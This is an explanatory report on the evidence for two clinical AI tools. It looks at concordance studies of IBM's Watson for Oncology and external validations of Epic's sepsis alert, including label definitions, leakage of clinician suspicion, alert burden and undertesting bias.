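Some of the disagreement arose from differences in which drugs were available or listed, rather than from medical judgement. In one Chinese study, concordance was 77% for patients receiving additional treatment for early breast cancer but only 27.5% for those whose cancer had spread. Wu and colleagues report that 40.5% of the disagreements in the second group arose because Watson recommended CDK4/6 inhibitors, a class of drugs that was not available in China. For lung cancer, Chinese doctors used two drugs that Watson didn't list. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate that adding them would have raised concordance from 65.8% to 93.2%.

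A deployment shift can also sharply reduce concordance, even if the software stays the same. In South Korea, concordance for colorectal cancer that had spread was 64% until the national insurer began paying for biologic drugs. Doctors started using them, but Watson's recommendations still favoured the older chemotherapy, and concordance fell to 20%.

Guidelines also differ between countries. Gastric cancer surgery and the treatment that follows it differ between China and the United States, and Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason for the low concordance for gastric cancer in China. The Danish oncologists complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large European ones.

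The software also doesn't handle some facts about patients well. One man in China had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The standard cancer treatment could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill him, so his doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Another patient had a single poor kidney test, and Watson advised against a common drug combination. The doctors repeated the test a week later, got a normal enough result and used the combination.

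Local conditions don't explain all the disagreements with Watson. In a Chinese study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, clinicians gave reasons for each disagreement. Only 11% of the disagreements involved a treatment that was unavailable in China. In 33%, the clinicians said Watson's advice was inconsistent with the NCCN guidelines, which are American. Norden made the same complaint in the slides.

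### Why agreement is weak evidence of benefit

A concordance rate measures how often Watson and a group of doctors choose the same treatment. It contains no information about what happened to the patients, so it can't show whether Watson and the doctors were right when they agreed, or which was right when they differed.

Suwanvecho and colleagues compared Watson's green options with the treatments that doctors at the Bangkok hospital had chosen, in 313 pairs. The treatments were identical in 166 pairs. For the rest, a panel of the hospital's oncologists rated both treatments without knowing which came from the software. The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs (24% of all 313) and the doctors' choice unacceptable in 47 (15%). It rejected both in 28 pairs, including one for a patient with rectal cancer where both treatments were out of date. When the panel found both acceptable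 but preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctors' 14 times.

This is probably the most informative comparison of the group, and its results are fairly favorable to Watson, whose options were usually acceptable. But "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice, which gave its doctors an advantage. The choice of cases favored Watson, because the researchers included only those for which its options were available in Thailand. IBM also funded the work and employed several of its authors. The panel judged treatments on paper, as the trainers in New York had done.

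A few studies did look at survival. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that gastric cancer patients in Qingdao whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the rest. The difference may not be due to the advice, because doctors often depart from standard treatment when a patient is too frail for it or can't afford it, and such patients tend to do worse whatever they receive. Wu and colleagues raise a similar concern about a colorectal cancer study, in which patients with advanced disease had both lower concordance and poorer survival. Researchers can adjust for the stage of the cancer, but not for frailty that was never recorded.

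Seeing the software's advice can itself raise agreement. Wu and colleagues list an American study in which breast cancer novices agreed with Watson in 62.5% of cases before they saw its advice and 87.9% afterwards, while the figure for breast cancer experts stayed at 80.8%. The novices may have learned from Watson or simply deferred to it. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at the Bangkok hospital, called the system incredibly beneficial there. It may well have been, since the alternative was treatment by generalists. But Chen's company was the majority owner of the Mongolian hospital, and the high agreement there doesn't show that Watson's advice was right.

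Specialists gain little from software that agrees with them, even when the agreement is justified. Some hospitals adapted Watson to local practice, which should make it agree with their doctors more often. Chen said the Bangkok oncologists saw little point in having the software repeat what they had just taught it.

A trial that gave Watson's advice to some doctors and withheld it from others could have measured the benefit directly. Norden defended the lack of such a trial to STAT in 2017 by saying that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison doesn't work very well, because everyone agrees about what happens without a parachute, whereas specialists in the concordance studies often disagreed about the right treatment. Norden also cautioned in slides that a rigorous study at that point "could be embarrassing at best".

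### The MD Anderson audit

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on its own system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, and shelved it in late 2016. It was for patients with leukaemia and lung cancer, and clinicians were to use it "to offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", according to the audit that followed, quoted in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). People often cite this second IBM cancer project as proof that Watson gave bad advice, but IBM told STAT that it was separate from Watson for Oncology.

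The University of Texas System's auditors put the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The main findings of their report, "Special Review of Procurement Procedures", were about purchasing. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that MD Anderson had skirted the university system's purchasing rules. Most of the agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC had not gone through competitive bidding, according to a press report carried by MacSurfer.

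According to a Forbes account quoted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*, the auditors also noted that the project had moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and that planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place. These are signs of a badly run project, but the auditors did not assess the quality of the system's advice. Selanikio's *The Shaming of Watson* similarly objects to treating the closure as a technical failure.

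Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT that the team spent many hours getting Watson to read medical records, with their acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients would be too few to discover which kinds of patient respond to which treatment. Watson for Oncology had 635 lung cancer cases, but it only had to reproduce what doctors at one hospital would choose.

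### Which faults better training could have fixed

Norden's slides proposed two remedies, which would have fixed different problems. One was to add cases until they reflected practice at Memorial Sloan Kettering, with statisticians setting the minimum numbers. This would probably have helped the man with severe bleeding. A lung cancer specialist is unlikely to have knowingly recommended bevacizumab for him, so probably no training case combined his cancer with his bleeding. If so, the cases covered too narrow a range of patients, and ordinary supervised training on more patients, with a proper test, had a good chance of catching the problem.

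The other remedy was to change the labels by starting from standard guidelines, adapting them to each country, and marking Memorial Sloan Kettering's own preferences as such. Extra cases could not have solved the Danish oncologists' problem, because a model trained on more examples of the New York hospital's preferences would only have reproduced them more faithfully. Neither proposal would have added patients' outcomes to the labels, and STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either one.

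IBM's marketing was a separate problem that better training would not have fixed. John Kelly, a senior vice president, said in 2018 that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later said she was referring to Watson in general. A hospital that believed these statements would have thought the software had learned from the outcomes of thousands of real patients, and would have had good reason to defer to it when its own doctors disagreed. The advice actually came from one or two doctors per cancer, working through invented cases, and a hospital that knew this would have treated it as a second opinion.

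## How well did the Epic sepsis alert work outside its maker's own tests?

Epic Systems, which sells health record software to many American hospitals, trained its sepsis alert on the records of several hundred thousand real patient encounters, far more data than Watson's trainers had. That makes the Epic Sepsis Model a better test of supervised training than Watson for Oncology, and researchers have checked it on more than a million hospital visits.

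### How version 1 worked

Epic released version 1 in 2018. Its training data came from three health systems and covered the years 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of supervised model. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

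probability of sepsis = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Here the x's are facts about the patient, the w's are the weights that training chooses, and b is a constant. The penalty increases with the size of the weights, which makes the model less likely to rely on coincidences in the training records. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic facts, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Clinicians see a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 6 means an estimated 6% chance of sepsis.

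Epic's own documents report an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

Bennett and colleagues, who included an Epic employee, ran an early test at five hospitals in Colorado. They counted a patient as septic if the hospital had recorded a diagnosis code for sepsis, which it had done for 18% of 8,206 hospital stays. With an alert threshold of 5, the model flagged 66% of the septic patients, and 44% of the patients it flagged were septic. Its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the early warning score the hospitals already used.

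The timing was less encouraging, with scores reaching the threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. So in many cases a doctor probably suspected sepsis well before an alert would have appeared. Bennett and colleagues point out that the model didn't run in the hospitals' emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

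### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports what it describes as the first independent validation of the Epic alert. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%), and the alert's AUROC was 0.63.

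At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12%. Sensitivity was 33% and specificity was 83%.

The researchers also asked how much the alerts could have added to what doctors were already doing. They counted antibiotics as timely if given before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, or 7% of all the septic patients. Some news reports mistakenly described this as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which would be a much worse result.

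The number of patients whom doctors treated late can be worked out roughly from another figure. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 septic patients the model failed to flag still got timely antibiotics. Together these numbers give the following breakdown of the septic patients:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Timely antibiotics | 660 | about 1,025 |
| No timely antibiotics | 183 | about 684 |

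Version 1 of the model flagged about 39% of the patients whom doctors treated promptly, but only 21% of those they didn't. The second group most needed a warning, yet for them the model was hardly better than chance, since an alert that went off at random for 18% of stays would have flagged about 18% of them.

Obvious cases are easier for both doctors and software to recognise. Version 1 also used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have contributed to its poor results, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. If a doctor's decision to treat raises the score, the model can look accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

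### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", whereas attending physicians and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false positives. It also said the researchers had ignored the tuning that a hospital must do before using the model.

Epic's complaint about the threshold is weak. Michigan Medicine itself had adopted a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have lowered sensitivity below 33%. The threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Epic's complaint about tuning is stronger, as the later version of its model would show.

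Epic also used one of the study's numbers to defend the model. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified "183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". This is a fair point, because finding even some of these patients sooner could save lives. But staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged patients to find them, or 38 for each one found. Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to fewer sepsis deaths, a claim that accuracy figures cannot confirm or refute.

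"Epic isn't wrong in their analysis," says Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what to count as sepsis, and when. Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies apply, and they removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

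Both results can therefore be correct. Epic's range describes how well the model predicted its own labels, while the Michigan figure is closer to what a hospital would want to know before buying an early warning system. A hospital with only Epic's documents would have struggled to see the difference. The researchers complained about an "underbelly" of confidential performance documents that nobody had peer-reviewed. Epic answered that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs. That may be true, but it did not help anyone outside those hospitals.

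### Reports from other hospitals

In July 2021, a month after the Michigan study, STAT published an investigation of Epic's algorithms. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify the condition in advance and often raised false alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Some hospitals reported benefits for patients after refining the model, which took at least a year. This supports Epic's argument about tuning, but it also shows that tuning required a lot of work from Epic's customers.

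STAT also found that Epic gave financial incentives to hospitals that used its algorithms, so wide adoption is poor evidence that hospitals had checked the algorithms and were satisfied with the results.

The alert performed worse at two emergency departments in Houston, Texas, than in Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to the Houston departments during 2023. Their patients were mostly Hispanic or Black and had lower incomes. The study defined sepsis using Sepsis-3 and kept Epic's recommended threshold of 6. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%.

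Among the septic patients who triggered an alert, the median warning time was zero minutes, meaning that half had already met the definition of sepsis when the alert appeared. Specificity was 95.3%, close to the 95.5% that the researchers got from a simulated alert that fired at random. Any tool that flags few patients will have a high specificity, because most patients don't have sepsis. Counting alerts at any point in the hospital stay raises the sensitivity to about 42% and the positive predictive value to 31%, but many of those alerts came too late to help.

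*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model, including the Michigan one, and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The entire interval is below the range Epic had reported. Results varied widely between hospitals.

### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022, replacing the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees. This method builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can capture combinations, such as a blood pressure that is worrying only in a patient with a fever. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum, which misses such combinations unless somebody adds them by hand.

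Epic also changed the labels from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a definition it said hadn't existed when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It began to recommend training the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

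Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, followed that advice. Epic supplied the model's structure, input list and training settings. Mass General Brigham's staff matched each input to their own records, then fitted the model to about 250,000 past encounters (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

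The largest test of the new version is the 2026 study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, which covers 227,091 encounters in four health systems. All four had trained the model locally. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alert would flag 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
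| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded as too early | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than one between the new figures and those from 2021. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better on every measure at every site.

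The newer version also did better than version 1 at predicting sepsis before doctors suspected it. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and its median warning ahead of the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Kamran and colleagues had found that version 1's AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, on predictions made before treatment.

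These results may be too favourable, because clinicians could see version 2's alerts during the study, and the alerts may have influenced the orders that help determine the labels. The researchers checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis hadn't changed after the switch. It is also reassuring that when Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters without showing anyone the scores, they got an AUROC of 0.89.

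However, an AUROC this high depends partly on which patients are in the sample. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. Much of the AUROC comes from ranking these people below the seriously ill, which doctors can usually do without help. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. That is still useful, but it is lower for the patients doctors are more likely to be unsure about.

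### The alert burden

Even the improved model raises far more false alarms than true ones. The figures for version 2 at Michigan show why. Of every 1,000 encounters left after the exclusions, 41 involve sepsis and 959 don't. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%:

- true alarms: 41 × 0.60 ≈ 25
- false alarms: 959 × 0.17 ≈ 163
- share of flagged patients who have sepsis: 25 / (25 + 163) ≈ 13%

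The alert also misses the other 16 septic patients. It raises so many false alarms mostly because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it, so a modest improvement in the model wouldn't remove them. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4% for half of the flagged patients to have sepsis.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during the first hour if the results of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, are not yet available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic in that first hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting these patients as cases without a usable warning would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

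Staff may also face more than 188 alerts per 1,000 encounters, because the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. If each score is counted separately, hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method of counting can affect the result. The researchers ran version 2 silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, without local training, and evaluated the same scores at the patient level and at the prediction level.

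The usual method gives each stay one score. The researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for patients without it. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

The other method tested, at every hour of each stay, whether the highest score from the previous two hours predicted the onset of sepsis in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

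Suppose a patient triggers an alert every day for five days and develops sepsis a few hours after the last one. An evaluation that counts by patient records one success. But the doctors have had four false alarms before the true one, and by the fifth day they may have stopped paying attention. The usual method discards those four alerts because it selects which scores to count based on the date of onset, which nobody knew at the time.

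Differences in length of stay also make the model look more accurate. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 6.8 days, compared with 4.7 hours for those without it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm.

Counting by prediction is closer to what a clinician experiences when an alert appears, though the result depends on choices such as the eight-hour window. A hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watch list might reasonably care more about the count by patient. Tuttle and colleagues don't consider either method definitive. With local training, the AUROC by prediction was considerably higher in other studies. It was 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham. In the larger test, it was 0.81 to 0.85 over 12 hours at three of the four systems and 0.75 at the fourth, Michigan.

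Hospitals often try to reduce the burden by muting alerts for some hours after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this, though they note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. Muting may even make the alerts less useful. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by prediction dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

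### What better supervision repaired

The switch to version 2 is good evidence that better supervised training can fix some of a model's faults. Version 2 ranked patients by sepsis risk better than version 1 at all four sites, and its alerts more often came before doctors suspected sepsis.

Epic changed the labels, the type of model and the training procedure together, so it is harder to tell which change caused the improvement. Local training probably doesn't explain all of it, since Tuttle and colleagues found a patient-level AUROC of 0.86 without it. Their hospitals and methods differed from those in the other studies, though, so the comparison is rough. The four-system study did not test the model without local training.

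The model's scores remain poorly calibrated. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. Thresholds also differed between hospital systems in the four-system study. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 when it needed Michigan's 14 would flag far fewer septic patients than expected, so each hospital has to test the model on its own patients even after training it on their records.

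Better training also hasn't solved the problem of the first hour, when the model has too little information. Sepsis-3 labels depend on doctors' orders, so results based on them can't show how often version 2 would flag patients whose sepsis doctors missed altogether.

Wong, Currey and colleagues studied the alerts just after each hospital switched to version 2. They did not design their study to measure effects on mortality, so it does not establish whether version 2 saves lives.

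Many hospitals have yet to receive Epic's improvements to the alert. Dutta and colleagues report Epic figures showing that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2 in May 2025. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original, though Epic's figures don't show how many hospitals they operate. When the pooled results for version 1 appeared in 2026, Epic replied that they largely concerned its first-generation models and pointed to the newer validation, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is a reasonable defence of version 2, but the pooled results remain relevant to hospitals that still use version 1.

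## Do sepsis labels record the illness, or what clinicians did about it?

No single test can confirm sepsis, so training or checking an alert on thousands of records requires a rule for deciding who had it. Epic used billing codes for version 1 of its alert and Sepsis-3 for version 2, and outside researchers have used other rules. Most of these rules depend partly on what clinicians did, such as ordering a blood culture.

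### Four rules for deciding who had sepsis

Besides billing codes and Sepsis-3, American researchers often use SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services use the SEP-1 measure to report on the quality of hospitals' sepsis care. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Adult Sepsis Event to track how common sepsis is.

| Label | What the record must contain | What that depends on |
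|---|---|---|
| Billing code | A diagnosis code for sepsis | Somebody recognising sepsis and recording it |
| Sepsis-3 | A culture and antibiotics close together in time, and a two-point rise in an organ-failure score | Orders for cultures and antibiotics |
| SEP-1 | Two signs of inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, and a sign of organ failure within six hours of them | Vital signs, and any blood tests that clinicians ordered |
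| Adult Sepsis Event | A culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ failure | Orders for cultures and antibiotics, and some other treatments |

The table gives SEP-1 in the form that researchers compute from records, which differs somewhat from the official measure.

*Sepsis in silico* (2025), a review of ways to identify sepsis in electronic records, reports that billing codes have high specificity but low sensitivity, so they miss many cases.

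Researchers who agree on Sepsis-3 can still compute it differently. In their 2026 test of version 2, Wong and colleagues required antibiotics to start between 72 hours before the culture order and 24 hours after it. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* (2025), a study of another sepsis model, allows them to start up to 72 hours after the order. A patient who starts antibiotics two days after the culture order could therefore be labeled septic only in the 2025 study.

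The Adult Sepsis Event depends most heavily on treatment. Patients meet its criteria for lung or circulatory failure only if they receive a treatment, and *The future of healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (2025) criticises this requirement for favouring patients who are eligible for aggressive care. The same review puts both the definition's sensitivity and its positive predictive value at 70%. An automated version of Sepsis-3 in Sweden reached 89% and 88%, so labels computed from records can be fairly accurate overall.

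Sepsis labels can miss septic patients whom nobody treats, for whom an alert would be most useful. Suppose a doctor mistakes sepsis for dehydration, orders no culture and sends the patient home. The label will be "no sepsis", so the evaluation will count an alert as a false alarm and the absence of one as a correct result. A model trained on this record also learns that such symptoms are harmless.

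### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Clinicians' decisions can also affect a model through its inputs, a problem researchers call label leakage. Version 1, for example, used antibiotics as a predictor. In a logistic regression, switching an input from 0 to 1 multiplies the predicted odds of sepsis by exp(w), where w is the input's weight. If the weight for antibiotics were 1.5 (an invented figure), the first dose would multiply those odds by about 4.5. A patient's score would jump from 2 to about 8, past Michigan's alert threshold of 6, with no change in the patient's condition. Training may well produce a weight this large, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis.

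Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much version 1's accuracy depended on scores generated after doctors had begun to act. They examined 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis by either the SEP-1 or the Adult Sepsis Event criteria. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria.

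| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The results fit this explanation. Doctors often order a blood culture because they strongly suspect sepsis, and counting only scores from before the culture lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. Counting only scores from before intravenous fluids lowered it to just 0.61.

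Leakage is probably only part of the explanation, though. The model also has less data early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that much of the drop in Epic's model would have occurred without leakage, because sepsis is hard to predict that early.

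In reply, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model in different workflows had reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and had given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without using more of them. This doesn't contradict the Michigan figures, since an alert about a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis could still speed up treatment, for example by prompting a nurse to act. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

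The 44% figure matches a before-and-after study that Dutta and colleagues consider highly prone to bias, partly because it used billing codes to identify septic patients. When a hospital starts paying more attention to sepsis, its staff may recognise and code milder cases. Suppose a hospital codes 100 patients as septic one year and 20 of them die. The next year it codes a similar 100 patients, 20 of whom die, plus 60 patients with milder illness, who all survive. The odds of death have fallen by 43%, from 20:80 to 20:140, but the number of deaths hasn't changed. The study may have found a real benefit, but its design can't rule out this explanation.

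### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues show how much an alert's measured accuracy depends on the choice of label. They tested the same version 2 scores from 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham against three definitions of sepsis. The hospital system had trained the model on Sepsis-3.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
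| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC for patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Average precision | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

Average precision is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Random predictions would give a value equal to the incidence, so SEP-1's lower figure partly reflects how few patients meet that definition. Average precision is about 8 times the incidence for Sepsis-3, 13 times for SEP-1 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event.

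At least 3,466 encounters counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3 but not under SEP-1. The definitions differ most for people who went home from the emergency department. Of 135,163 such visits, 374 met the Sepsis-3 definition and only 6 met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, probably because the latter requires sustained antibiotic treatment.

None of these results shows which definition is closest to the illness. Dutta and colleagues note that experts designed Sepsis-3 to predict how patients with a suspected infection will fare, rather than to identify true cases of sepsis.

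The study also tested whether version 2 relies on clinicians' suspicion, by counting only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. Accuracy didn't fall for Sepsis-3, but this offers little reassurance because the study's version of Sepsis-3 set onset at the time of the culture or antibiotics. The main analysis had therefore already left out most of the scores that this check was meant to remove from septic patients' records. Accuracy fell slightly for SEP-1, which takes its onset from vital signs and organ function.

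Lactate orders are a better check because Sepsis-3 does not use them to date onset. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which is hard to explain by lower accuracy alone. The restriction may have left a sample in which sepsis was more common and patients were harder to tell apart.

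In the four-system study, by contrast, the same restriction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02, so version 2 probably depends less on clinicians' suspicion than version 1 did. Its inputs still include medications and procedures, though.

### When clinicians would have started treatment

A sepsis label can identify the right patient but give the wrong time. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). Version 2's median warning at Mass General Brigham, 3.4 hours before onset, would come more than three hours after the time these clinicians chose,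 although the two studies involved different patients.

The gap may be smaller on a real ward. Every case in the survey was sepsis, and clinicians answering a questionnaire may suspect it sooner than they would during a busy shift. In the Michigan records, doctors who ordered antibiotics for septic patients did so a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, though those records used different criteria.

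Developers can correct for some of this by moving the label earlier. In the 2019 PhysioNet data, each septic patient's hourly label turns positive six hours before the computed onset, according to *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026). That is close to the seven hours in the survey. But the shift is the same for every patient, and it can't add a positive label for a patient whose doctors never suspected an infection.

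### Groups that doctors test less often

Missing labels are more harmful if they are concentrated in one group of patients. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analyse what happens when doctors test some groups less often than others and developers label every untested patient negative. They call the difference in testing rates "disparate censorship". For a perfectly accurate test, the label is

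recorded label = true condition × tested

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An untested patient always gets a 0.

Consider an invented example with two groups of patients who have the same symptoms and the same risk of sepsis:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 100 |
| Septic patients whom doctors test | 90 | 60 |
| Share labelled septic | 9% | 6% |

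If the model can tell the groups apart, perhaps from their past visits or the hospital they use, it will learn a risk of 9% for group A and 6% for group B. With an alert threshold of 8%, it will flag everyone in group A and nobody in group B, although the true risk is 10% in both. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the predicted risks would match the rates in the recorded labels. If the lack of alerts then led doctors to test group B even less, the next set of labels would miss more of that group's sepsis cases.

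Unequal testing doesn't always have this effect. Chang and colleagues show that a model will perform equally well in both groups if they have the same measurements and the same risks, because it can't distinguish them. When one group was at higher risk in simulations, undertesting that group produced a gap in AUROC, but even severe undertesting of the lower-risk group produced a gap of at most 0.01. A gap can also appear when an illness causes different symptoms in different groups, as heart attacks can in women and men, and doctors don't account for this when deciding whom to test.

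These results are about how well the model ranks patients, not how well it is calibrated.

Real hospitals test some groups of patients more than others, though the differences may be small. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Matching patients by age, sex, main complaint and triage score reduced this gap from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

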